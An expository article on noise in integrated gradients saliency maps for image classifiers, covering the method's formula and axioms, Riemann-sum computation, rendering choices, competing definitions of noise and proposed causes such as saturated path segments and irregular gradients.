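# Noise in integrated gradients saliency maps and the methods proposed to reduce it

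## How integrated gradients produces a saliency map

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. For an image classifier, IG gives each pixel an attribution, a number that represents the pixel's share of the output. Displaying the attributions as an image produces a saliency map, whose bright areas should show the parts of the picture the prediction depends on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and applied it to photographs, retinal scans, written questions, machine translation and molecules.

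For photographs, the maps often highlight both the object and scattered pixels that have no visible connection to it. Researchers call these scattered pixels noise. Several groups have published methods to reduce it, most of which change part of the calculation that produces the map.

### Class scores and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes pixel intensities and returns a score for each class. A colour image has three intensities per pixel (red, green and blue), so an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. The class with the highest score becomes the label. Most networks also apply softmax, a formula that converts the raw scores into probabilities adding up to one. An explanation can target either the raw score or the probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw score, because lower scores for other classes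 are enough to raise a class's probability. Sundararajan and colleagues define the output as a number between 0 and 1, which fits a probability. Below, F(x) is either output for one class at image x.

The partial derivative of F with respect to one intensity xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ alone changes slightly. The gradient is the list of all these partial derivatives. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, computes the whole list in one backward pass, so a gradient map takes very little compute.

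Simonyan and colleagues explained why the gradient can measure a pixel's importance by starting from a linear score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it very close to a given image, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives. Pixels with large partial derivatives need to change least to affect the score most, and one can expect many of them to lie on the object.

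The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the image, which can be very different from how much each pixel contributed to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 its derivative is 0, so the gradient assigns x no importance, although x is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0.

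This levelling off is usually called saturation. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes a saturating feature as one with a strong global effect but a small local derivative. Saturation is common in real classifiers. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) plots the correct-class output of Inception V4, a network trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet, as the input moves from a baseline image to the full photograph. The output rises early, flattens quickly, and is barely changing by the time the input reaches the full photograph. A gradient taken at the full photograph therefore comes from the flat part of the curve.

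### The integral and the baseline

IG collects gradients over the whole climb. It needs a starting image x′, the baseline, in which the evidence for the class is absent; for photographs this is usually an entirely black image. The method then moves from x′ to x in a straight line, through the images x′ + α(x − x′) with α running from 0 to 1. With a black baseline these are copies of the same photograph at increasing brightness. The attribution of intensity i is

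IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average of the partial derivative along the line, and the factor in front is the total change in intensity. In the one-input example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output that the plain gradient missed.

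For the function f(a, b) = 3a + 4b, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1), the partial derivatives are 3 and 4 at every point, so their averages along the line from baseline to input are also 3 and 4. IG multiplies each average by the change in that input, which gives attributions of 2 × 3 = 6 for a and 1 × 4 = 4 for b. These sum to 10, which equals f(2, 1) − f(0, 0). The gradient alone would rank b above a, but a accounts for more of the output because it is further from its baseline value.

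Few people would dispute attributing 6 to a and 4 to b. Setting a back to zero lowers the output by 6 and setting b back to zero lowers it by 4, regardless of the other feature's value, so there is no joint effect to divide between them. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that practitioners already multiply coefficients by feature values when they debug linear models, and Smilkov and colleagues also treat weight times input as the natural meaning of a contribution in a linear system.

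The choice of baseline affects the attributions even in this example. If the baseline were (2, 0) instead of (0, 0), input a would not change along the path and would receive no attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore want a baseline that has an output near zero, so that the attributions account for the output at x itself, and that carries no signal of its own. A picture of a microscope with tiny, deliberate alterations might have an elephant score of zero, but if it were used as the baseline, traces of those alterations could appear in the attributions for a picture of an elephant. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the two conditions, though Sundararajan and colleagues found that black may give cleaner-looking edges.

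With any fixed-colour baseline, an intensity equal to its baseline value has a distance factor of zero, so its attribution is zero however much the network relies on it. In the maps of Sturmfels and colleagues, IG with a black baseline leaves the black parts of a killer whale unmarked. They draw an analogy with a medical model, where a blood sugar of 0 puts a patient in mortal danger but gets no attribution in the model's prediction of risk if the baseline is also 0.

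### Other paths

The straight line is one choice among many. Let γ(α) be any smooth path of images with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x, and let γᵢ′(α) be the speed at which intensity i changes along it. The corresponding attribution is

Aᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(α) dα

Sundararajan and colleagues call every method of this form a path method. On the straight line, the speed is the constant xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the formula reduces to IG.

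The path makes no difference for 3a + 4b, because the gradient is the same everywhere, but it does matter when inputs interact. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, use the product F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). If the path is drawn in a square with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the attribution of x₁ is the area under the path and the attribution of x₂ is the area above it. The straight line halves the square and gives ½ to each input. If the path instead raises x₁ to 1 before changing x₂, x₁ receives 0, because changing it has no effect on the product while x₂ is 0, and x₂ receives the entire 1. There are an enormous number of possible paths from a baseline to a photograph, and a deep network has many interactions between pixels, so the choice of path can change the saliency map considerably.

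### Completeness and the other axioms

In each of these examples the attributions add up to the change in the output. This property is completeness, and it holds for every path. To see why, treat the output along the path as a function of α alone, F(γ(α)). Its derivative is the directional derivative, the rate at which the output changes as one moves along the path. By the chain rule, this rate is a sum over the inputs:

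dF(γ(α))/dα = Σᵢ ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(α)

Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. On the left, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives F(x) − F(x′). On the right, each term of the sum integrates to one attribution. Hence

Σᵢ Aᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

which is the fundamental theorem for line integrals, written out input by input.

Proving completeness for neural networks takes extra care because ReLU has a kink at zero, where it has no derivative. The original paper assumed that completeness holds for any continuous function with derivatives almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas gave a counterexample, Cantor's staircase, a continuous curve that rises from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Their corrected theorem requires the function to have bounded steepness (Lipschitz continuity) and a gradient at almost every point of the path. The condition on the path is needed because a path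 can run along a kink, as the line x = y does for the function max(x, y). Common networks meet the steepness condition, so completeness holds in practice.

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues note in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) that completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not their individual values. For example, two background pixels with attributions of +0.3 and −0.3 cancel in the sum but still show up in the map.

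Sundararajan and colleagues built their case for IG on several such properties, or axioms, because every empirical test they could think of mixed up the faults of the explanation with those of the model and of the altered test images. Later papers use the same list to defend their own variants:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
- Sensitivity (a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only and their outputs differ, that feature has a non-zero attribution.
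- Sensitivity (b), also known as dummy: a feature on which the function does not depend has an attribution of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function have the same attributions, however differently their engineers built them.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the function, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they have equal attributions.

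The plain gradient violates sensitivity (a), as the one-input network showed. Completeness implies sensitivity (a) because, when the input and baseline differ in only one feature, that feature's attribution must equal the whole difference in output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies implementation invariance on the grounds that an attribution may otherwise carry information about the network's architecture. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two older methods that pass the score back through the network layer by layer, violate implementation invariance.

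The axioms restrict attribution to path methods but do not require IG's straight-line path. A theorem from the economics of cost sharing, which Sundararajan and colleagues take from Eric Friedman, shows that only path methods always satisfy completeness, sensitivity (b), linearity and implementation invariance together. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that symmetry then leaves the straight line as the only admissible path, but Lerma and Lucas constructed a counterexample. Their rule chooses a straight path whenever two features are equal at the baseline and also equal at the input, and a bent path otherwise, which satisfies the symmetry axiom as worded. They regard this construction as artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines without a justification.

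Methods that average over several paths can give different attributions from IG, which uses a single straight line. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the line. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values, attributes ½ to each. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced IG, acknowledges that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

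### Computing the integral

No one can solve the integral exactly for a deep network, so software replaces it with a Riemann sum. It places points x₀, x₁, …, xₘ along the path from baseline to input, computes the gradient at each point, multiplies it pixel by pixel with the step to the next point, and adds up the products:

Aᵢ(x) ≈ Σⱼ ∂F(xⱼ)/∂xᵢ × (xⱼ₊₁,ᵢ − xⱼ,ᵢ)

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, treat each term of this sum as an explanation of how the model's output changes over one step. The products from step j, added over all pixels, approximate the change in output from xⱼ to xⱼ₊₁. In IG every step is the same, (x − x′)/m, so only the gradients vary between steps.

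The accuracy of the attribution depends on the number of steps, m. In the one-input example, the true attribution is 1. The formula above takes the gradient at the start of each step. With five steps from 0 to 2, three of the five derivatives are 1, so the attribution is 1.2. The original paper takes the gradient at the end of each step, which gives two derivatives of 1 and an attribution of 0.8. With 25 steps, the original paper's rule gives 0.96.

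Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, which was highly nonlinear. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 points for photographs. The experiments in *Guided Integrated Gradients* and *IDGI* used 200 steps, which *IDGI* calls a "step size of 200".

By completeness, the attributions should sum to F(x) − F(x′), so a large gap between the two means that more steps are needed. There is no fixed threshold for a large gap, but Sturmfels and colleagues suggest comparing it with the size of the output. A small gap doesn't guarantee that each pixel's attribution is accurate, because errors in individual pixels can cancel in the sum.

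### From numbers to a picture

Integrated gradients gives each pixel three signed attributions, one per colour channel, but a greyscale saliency map needs a single value per pixel. There is no standard way to convert them, and Smilkov and colleagues warn that the choice can greatly affect the impression a map makes.

The first step is to combine each pixel's three channel values into a single strength. Sundararajan and colleagues add the values, while Simonyan and colleagues, for their gradient maps, kept the largest absolute value. A pixel with channel values of 0.5, −0.4 and 0 has a strength of 0.1 under the first rule and 0.5 under the second, so the same pixel can be nearly invisible in one map and conspicuous in another.

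A negative attribution means that changing the pixel from its baseline value lowered the output. In the usual dataset of handwritten digits, which are always white on black, positive values indicate evidence for the class, so the sign is worth keeping. On ImageNet, Smilkov and colleagues obtained clearer pictures from absolute values. They suggest this may be because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark background have gradients of opposite sign. But in the retinal scan that Sundararajan and colleagues show, each lesion has negative attributions in its interior and positive ones on its rim, which suggested to them that the network focuses on the boundary. Absolute values would hide this change of sign. They also do not add up to the difference in output between the image and the baseline, and positive and negative noise that cancels in the signed sum no longer cancels.

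A few pixels usually have values far above the others. If the highest value sets the scale, the rest of the map may be almost entirely black. The common fix is to cap values at the 99th percentile, so that the top 1% of pixels appear equally white. Sturmfels and colleagues do this after summing the channels and taking the absolute value. Capping makes weak attributions more visible everywhere, in the background as well as on the object, so an uncapped map can look cleaner than a capped one made from the same values.

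The photograph itself can also be visible in the saliency map. With a black baseline, the distance factor in IG is the pixel's own intensity, so a sharp edge in the photograph can produce a sharp edge in the map even where the gradients have none. Some of the original paper's figures also use the attributions to scale the brightness of the photograph. The results look crisp, but it is hard to tell how much of that comes from the network. Comparing two published maps by eye is fair only if both were converted to images in the same way.

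Careful rendering does not remove the scatter. Inception V4 classified a photograph of a goldfinch correctly and with high confidence, but the map that Sturmfels and colleagues show for it highlights the green background. Kapishnikov and colleagues open their paper with a similar case, a photograph that the network labels "house finch". The IG map, computed from a black baseline, places part of the attribution on the bird, as expected, but also contains substantial noise. The noise is visibly weaker in the adjacent map from their own method, Guided IG, which follows a different path from the same black image to the same photograph.

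## What is meant by noise in an attribution map

Most people would call the scattered attributions around the house finch noise, but the papers that propose ways to reduce noise use the word in at least five senses. A method can reduce noise in one sense while increasing it in another.

### Five definitions

Kapishnikov and colleagues describe noise as attribution "in regions that are not related to the predicted class". This is off-target attribution. It depends on where a pixel lies, so someone has to decide which regions are related to the class. In their experiments, human annotators did. The quantity that their method, Guided IG, tries to minimise is a different one:

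ℓ = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(α)| dα

ℓ is the path formula with an absolute value inside the integral, summed over all inputs. By completeness, ℓ is at least |F(x) − F(x′)|, the size of the change in output. It equals this minimum when no contribution along the path has the opposite sign to the total change. Any excess comes from positive and negative contributions that cancel each other. The formula doesn't account for location, so a background pixel that steadily increases the output does not raise ℓ above its minimum.

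Yang and colleagues look for noise within each step of the path by splitting the step into two movements. The first follows the gradient just far enough to produce the step's whole change in output. The second goes from there to the next point on the path, where the output is the same. They call this second movement the noise direction and count any attribution from it as noise. For F = 3a + 4b, a single step from (0, 0) to (2, 1) raises the output to 10. Moving along the gradient (3, 4) reaches an output of 10 at (1.2, 1.6). The remaining movement, (0.8, −0.6), adds 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the attribution of a and 4 × (−0.6) = −2.4 to that of b, so the two amounts cancel in the sum.

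Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, are concerned with instability. If the gradient varies irregularly between neighbouring images, a change too small to see can alter the map drastically while the prediction stays the same. They treat an attribution as the sum of a pixel's shares in each change of output along the path. Write D for the directional derivative and wᵢ for the share of pixel i. A slight change to the input then changes the attribution by approximately

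ΔAᵢ ≈ ∫₀¹ (wᵢ ΔD + Δwᵢ D) dα

The term wᵢ ΔD comes from a change in how the output varies along the path, which a faithful map should reflect, while Δwᵢ D comes from a change in the gradient that shifts the shares between pixels. Myana and colleagues try to limit this shift but do not treat all of it as noise, because differences in the gradient also distinguish one pixel from another. Their definition therefore has no fixed point at which useful variation becomes noise.

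Numerical error is the per-pixel difference between the Riemann sum and the exact integral. Kapishnikov and colleagues list it among the possible explanations for noisy maps. Yang and colleagues exclude it from their definition of noise, under which a perfectly computed integral can still be noisy. Numerical error is the only one of the five that must vanish as the number of steps grows.

The remaining sense of noise is visual speckle. Smilkov and colleagues describe highlighted pixels that seem randomly selected to a human eye. Whether pixels look random depends on the viewer and on how the software renders the map. Myana and colleagues instead calculate a score by passing a 3 × 3 filter over the map, with a weight of 4 on the central pixel, −2 on its four direct neighbours and 1 on the corners, then averaging the squared results and dividing by 36. The weights add up to zero, so an even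 area scores zero, while one whose values change sharply from pixel to pixel scores high. They use this score as a stand-in for instability that takes little compute, because they trace both speckle and instability to irregular gradients. However, the score describes a single map, so it doesn't directly measure instability, which is a difference between two maps.

### Three test cases

The table applies the five definitions to a classifier that relies on the background, a retinal scan where the evidence is a few tiny lesions, and a map that gives every pixel the same value. A verdict is wrong if an attribution is called noise even though it reflects what the model uses, or if a map is called clean even though it does not reflect what the model uses.

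| Definition | Reliance on background | Tiny lesions | Uniform map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-target attribution | Noisy if annotators outline only the object (wrong) | Clean if annotators mark the lesions (right) | Noisy (right) |
| Noise direction | Partly noisy (wrong in the linear example) | Depends on the gradient and the path | Clean (wrong) |
| Instability | Clean if the gradient is steady (right) | Depends on the gradient | Clean (wrong) |
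| Numerical error | Depends on the number of steps | Depends on the number of steps | Clean (right about the sum only) |
| Speckle | Clean if the background area is even (right) | Noisy (wrong) | Clean (wrong) |

Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which IG also highlights the leaf, and they point out that an object's surroundings may contribute to a prediction. In a simplified version, let a in F = 3a + 4b be a leaf pixel and b a butterfly pixel. IG correctly attributes 6 to the leaf pixel. If annotators outline the butterfly, all 6 units are off-target. By the definition of Yang and colleagues, 2.4 of them are noise. Yet ℓ is 10, its lowest possible value, so the formula behind Guided IG gives no excess. The gradient is constant and one step gives the exact integral, so there is no instability or numerical error either.

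Reading "not related to the predicted class" as "not used by the model" in the off-target definition would keep the leaf from counting as noise. But one would then have to know what the model uses before judging the map, and people compute the map to find that out.

Judging noise by eye can be misleading on retinal scans. Kapishnikov and colleagues tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on 165 images. They scored each method by how well its attributions separated the annotated regions from the rest of the image, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Integrated gradients (IG) scored 0.833. Averaging IG over noisy copies of the image, which reduces speckle, lowered the score to 0.637, about the same as the 0.643 scored by a simple edge detector that does not use the network. On ImageNet photographs, with an Inception network, the same averaging raised the score from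 0.655 to 0.773. They conclude that smoothing suits the retinal data badly because sparser attributions may be preferable there. The score measures agreement with the annotators, not with the network, and 165 images are few, but such a large drop suggests that isolated bright spots are not always noise.

The filter formula for speckle has the same weakness. If a single bright pixel is the only mark on a map, the formula counts its entire squared value as noise. For a solid 3 × 3 block, it counts about 5 per cent of the total squared value, but this rises to 44 per cent if the centre pixel is negative and the rim pixels are positive, all with the same magnitude. Sundararajan and colleagues found this pattern of opposite signs in the lesions of their retinal example.

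A uniform map reveals the opposite weakness. Suppose each of n pixels receives (F(x) − F(x′))/n. The map satisfies completeness and has no speckle. The shares never shift, so the term Δwᵢ D is always zero. A movement that leaves the output unchanged adds nothing, since there is no change to share out. Four of the five definitions therefore pass a map that says nothing about which pixels matter. Only off-target attribution catches it: if the object fills a fifth of the photograph, four fifths of the attribution lie outside it. (The map would be accurate for a network that responds only to average brightness, provided the photograph is evenly bright.)

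This case matters in practice because the method of Myana and colleagues has a temperature setting that makes its maps more uniform. In their experiments, the noise score kept improving as the temperature rose, but the scores for faithfulness and for locating the object peaked at an intermediate temperature. They therefore warn that low noise and high stability do not guarantee a faithful explanation.

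A non-uniform map can also look orderly yet carry no information about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some saliency methods depend on neither the model nor the data-generating process. They compare such methods to edge detection, which traces the outlines in an image without a trained network, and conclude that judging maps by appearance alone can be misleading.

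### Noisy map or noisy model

A speckled map may be a faulty picture of the model, or an accurate picture of a model with erratic sensitivities. Smilkov and colleagues raised both possibilities in 2017, when they introduced SmoothGrad, the averaging method used on the retinal scans. They wrote that pixels scattered across the image may be central to the network's decision, and that the question cannot be settled in advance. But they also proposed that the partial derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances and that these fluctuations are "essentially meaningless", which would make the map faulty.

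As evidence for their account, Smilkov and colleagues plotted the partial derivatives for one pixel as the image changed by an amount too small for a person to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives changed considerably, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. The researchers called their account a conjecture and asked for further evidence for or against it.

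A function with one input shows why this observation does not settle the matter. Let f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x). The output never differs from x by more than 0.01, but the derivative swings between −9 and 11. A derivative of −9 is accurate, because a small enough increase in x at that point lowers the output. But it is a poor guide to the importance of x, because increasing x from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 1. Averaging the derivative over a short interval gives a value near 1, which removes the ripple from the explanation but not from the function. Both sides can accept that real networks have such ripples, but they disagree about whether an explanation should include them.

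In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), Kim, Seo and colleagues set out to show that speckled maps can be untruthful. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, after replacing the upper left corner of every training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random values. The patch could not help with classification, and accuracy on the test images barely changed. But the gradient was consistently non-zero on the patch across the test data. They conclude that gradient maps can highlight completely uninformative pixels, though they add that not all noise is necessarily of this kind.

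Although the experiment shows that the patch is irrelevant to the task, the network may still respond to it. A non-zero derivative means that the output changes when the pixel does, so the maps correctly showed that this network had not learned to ignore the corner. Kim and colleagues also attribute the result to the network, which they say fails to filter out irrelevant features as it processes the image. In another experiment, on 100 images, they suppressed activations inside the network and found that those on the object affected the decision much more than those on the background. This supports the narrower claim that a gradient map can overstate how much the background matters.

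Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) later made a more explicit case for a noisy model in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They ask whether the scatter in gradient maps is noise at all or follows from the structure of the network. They argue mathematically that when neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated, as in images, sharp changes in the function a network computes appear as fine-grained variation across its gradient map. To test this, they trained networks that differed only in their activation function, replacing ReLU with versions whose kink they had rounded off to different degrees. On average, sharper kinks gave more fine-grained gradient maps. This held for three image datasets, one at two resolutions, with ten training runs for each.

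Since the explanation method stayed the same throughout, the difference between the maps must come from the networks. Smilkov and colleagues had already found that adding random noise to the training images also produced cleaner maps. Both results show that at least part of the speckle reflects how the network behaves, though neither shows that any particular speckled pixel matters to the classification. The dispute is still open, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) calls it uncertain whether such noise encodes real features of the model or results from limits of the attribution method.

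Most of this evidence concerns plain gradients. IG also depends on the choice of baseline and path, which gives the method more ways to introduce errors. Even if every gradient on the path accurately measures the model's sensitivity at a darkened copy of the photograph, the total can misrepresent what each pixel contributed to the output. Evidence that gradients are accurate is therefore not enough to show that a speckled IG map is accurate.

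Where the noise in a map comes from the model itself, removing it can hide how the model behaves. If a method removed the attribution from the random corner in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a user would wrongly infer that the corner had no effect on the network. Smilkov and colleagues note that researchers have exploited the few pixels with extreme gradients to make adversarial examples, which are images altered imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies them. Hiding the model's behavior can therefore matter for security, because someone checking a classifier for this weakness needs to see where its sensitivity is erratic.

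*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) presents theory and experiments in which smoothing makes maps less dependent on the randomness of training but moves them further from the original gradient and IG maps. That loss may be acceptable to a researcher who wants to learn from a network which signs of a disease appear in retinal scans, and who therefore has good reason to discard whatever changes from one training run to the next. An auditor of one particular network has no such reason, because that network's irregularities are part of what they are auditing.

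According to Mehrpanah and colleagues, smoothing after training explains a smoother surrogate function rather than the network itself, and they call the resulting discrepancy an "explanation gap". They propose training a smoother network instead, so that its gradient map is cleaner without being altered. That map describes the network it comes from, but the approach doesn't help someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

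## Where the noise comes from

Researchers have proposed at least six causes for the noise in IG maps. Some concern the network's gradients, others the way IG collects them. The evidence varies a lot in strength. For instance, measurements on thousands of photographs support the claim that saturated segments of the path contribute noise, but the claim that unfamiliar images along the path do so rests mainly on a mathematical argument.

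### Saturated segments

IG includes gradients from the part of the path where the output rises, which the plain gradient misses, but also from the flat part that follows. Including the flat part would do no harm if the gradients there were close to zero. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan et al., 2020) tested whether they are.

They cut the path at the first point where the output had completed 90 per cent of its rise, then computed IG separately for the rising part before the cut and the flat part after it. By completeness, the attributions from the flat part add up to only 10 per cent of the change in output. They measured the size of each map by the square root of the sum of its squared attributions, so that positive and negative values would not cancel. They also computed the cosine similarity between the two maps, which is 1 if the maps have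 the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. The averages below come from 2,500 ImageNet photographs, with a baseline of zeros and 200 steps.

| Network | Flat part's share of the path | Size of flat-part map relative to climb map | Similarity of full map to climb map | Similarity of full map to flat-part map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 72% | 2.48 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 62% | 1.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
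| VGG-19 | 51% | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

In all three networks, the full IG map resembles the map from the flat part more than the map from the climb. When the cut is moved to 99 per cent of the rise, the ratio is still 1.57 for Inception-v3 and 1.05 for ResNet-50, but it falls to 0.76 for VGG-19. Miglani and colleagues explain that the gradient is largest during the climb but stays well above zero for a long stretch of the path afterwards.

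Kapishnikov and colleagues found the same pattern in a single photograph. From α = 0.3 to the end of the path, the directional derivative was close to zero while the gradient stayed large. Both can be true because the directional derivative measures only the slope along the path. A walker who follows a contour line around a steep hill stays at the same height, although the ground slopes sharply to one side. An image with 150,528 intensities has a great many directions perpendicular to the path, and two directions chosen at random are almost exactly perpendicular. A large gradient on a flat stretch therefore doesn't indicate a fault in the network.

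A two-pixel example shows how a stretch of the path where the output stays flat can affect the attributions. Let pixels a and b both rise from 0 to 1 along the path. Over the first 30 per cent, the gradient is (2, 2), so each pixel receives 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and the output rises by 1.2. Over the last 70 per cent, the gradient is (5, −5). The output stays flat because the directional derivative is 5 − 5 = 0, but pixel a receives 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 and pixel b receives −3.5. The final attributions are 4.1 and −2.9. They add up to 1.2, as completeness requires, but they don't show that both pixels contributed equally to the rise in output.

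The +3.5 and −3.5 may not be noise. On the flat stretch, raising a alone by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.5, and raising b alone by 0.1 would lower it by 0.5. The output stays constant only because the two pixels change together. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, both amounts are pure noise because they come from movement that leaves the output unchanged. But a function such as 5a − 5b compares two pixels, and a map that gave both of them zero would hide the comparison.

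Such a comparison can help a network classify images. Suppose a lies on a bird and b on the background, and both become brighter in strong light. Subtracting b from a removes the effect of the lighting. Statisticians call b a suppressor variable. It has no statistical relation to the class, but it helps the model by cancelling a disturbance in another variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) proves that IG gives a non-zero attribution to the suppressor in a simple linear classifier. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines importance as statistical dependence between a feature and the target, which makes that attribution an error. This definition suits someone who wants to know which pixels carry evidence of a bird, but not someone who wants to know what the classifier computes, because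 the classifier does use b.

A test by Miglani and colleagues gives a partial answer for real networks. They removed pixels in order of attribution, first from the top of the ranking and then from the bottom, and measured the area between the two output curves. A ranking unrelated to the network's behaviour should give an area near zero. On Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 for attributions from the climb and 0.157 for those from the flat part. This suggests that the flat part holds some information about what the network uses, though less than the climb does. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) makes the stronger claim that gradients from saturated regions are low in quality, but bases it on how the gradients look in one example.

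The amount of saturated gradient also depends on whether one explains the raw class score or the probability after softmax. Miglani and colleagues used raw scores. If p is the class's probability, its gradient is the gradient of the raw score multiplied by p(1 − p), leaving aside the terms for other classes. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so explaining the probability removes most of the flat part's contribution when the network becomes nearly certain. If the probability instead levels off at 0.6, the factor stays at 0.24 for the rest of the path, much higher than at the start of the climb, so softmax gives the flat part more weight.

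### Correlated gradients

A long flat stretch would matter less if its gradients pointed in unrelated directions, because IG averages them. Suppose one pixel's derivative has a random error at each of m points on the path, with standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ between any two points. The standard deviation of the average error is then

σ √((1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m)

Averaging 200 independent errors (ρ = 0) reduces their standard deviation from σ to 0.07σ. With a correlation of only 0.1, the average has a standard deviation of 0.32σ, more than four times as large. Adding steps barely reduces this, because the extra steps sample the same correlated errors more densely. The standard deviation can never fall below σ√ρ, which is also about 0.32σ here.

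Kapishnikov and colleagues took the gradients for a photograph of a house finch at α = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and plotted the cosine similarity between each of these and the gradients at all other steps. They conclude that gradients along the path tend to correlate, so those pointing in wrong directions do not always cancel.

The plot covers one photograph, and cosine similarity cannot separate error from signal. The function 3a + 4b has the same gradient everywhere, so the cosine similarity between its gradients at any two points is 1, yet IG attributes its output without error. Showing that errors correlate would require knowing which part of each gradient is erroneous.

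Measurements by Miglani and colleagues offer indirect support from many more images. For Inception-v3, the flat part is about 2.6 times as long as the climb and produces a map about 2.5 times as large. For VGG-19, the two parts are almost equally long, but the map from the flat part is 1.73 times as large. Since individual gradients are smaller on the flat part, they must cancel less there than on the climb to produce maps this large. This inference is rough, because a few photographs with very small climb maps can raise an average of ratios.

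Kapishnikov and colleagues also tested IG on closed paths, which went from a photograph through two random points and back. They applied IG to each of the three legs and added up the attributions. They argue that the correct total for every pixel is zero, because each closed path has a reverse that cancels it. Across 10,000 such paths, drawn from 200 ImageNet photographs, IG gave non-zero totals in all three networks they tried.

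Interactions between inputs can produce these non-zero totals even without noise. For F = x₁x₂, a closed path can run from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (1, 1), then straight back to (0, 0). The first leg gives nothing to either input, the second gives 1 to x₂, and the third gives −½ to each. The totals are −½ for x₁ and +½ for x₂, although the function is smooth and every integral is exact. The closed-path test measures how strongly attributions depend on the path, and both real interactions between pixels and erratic gradients can cause that dependence.

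### Irregular gradients

The gradients themselves may also be erratic. Myana and colleagues trace unstable attributions to erratic gradients, which they blame on ordinary training because it rewards correct outputs without directly limiting how the gradient varies with the input.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how far a map can change while the output stays almost the same. They altered a photograph, for example of a dog, almost invisibly until its saliency map resembled that of another photograph, such as one of a cat. They did this for 100 photographs with each of six explanation methods, including IG. Their VGG-16 network's classifications never changed, and its output changed by a median of around 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

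Dombrowski and colleagues use curvature to explain why a small change to an image can turn the gradient sharply. All images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a small movement along it turns the gradient a long way. Moving 0.01 along the edge of a circle of radius 1 turns the perpendicular by about half a degree, while the same movement on a circle of radius 0.01 turns it by 57 degrees. They prove that the gradient's direction changes by at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. The theorem covers networks whose ReLU kinks have been rounded off, because a ReLU kink has unlimited curvature. More rounding makes the limit stricter.

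The theorem applies only to the direction of the plain gradient, although the experiments included IG. The experiments used a few thousand rounds of optimisation to search for the most damaging alteration. They show that a tiny alteration can change an IG map drastically, but not that curvature causes the speckle in the map of an ordinary photograph.

Other work links irregular gradients to network depth. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built randomly initialised, untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

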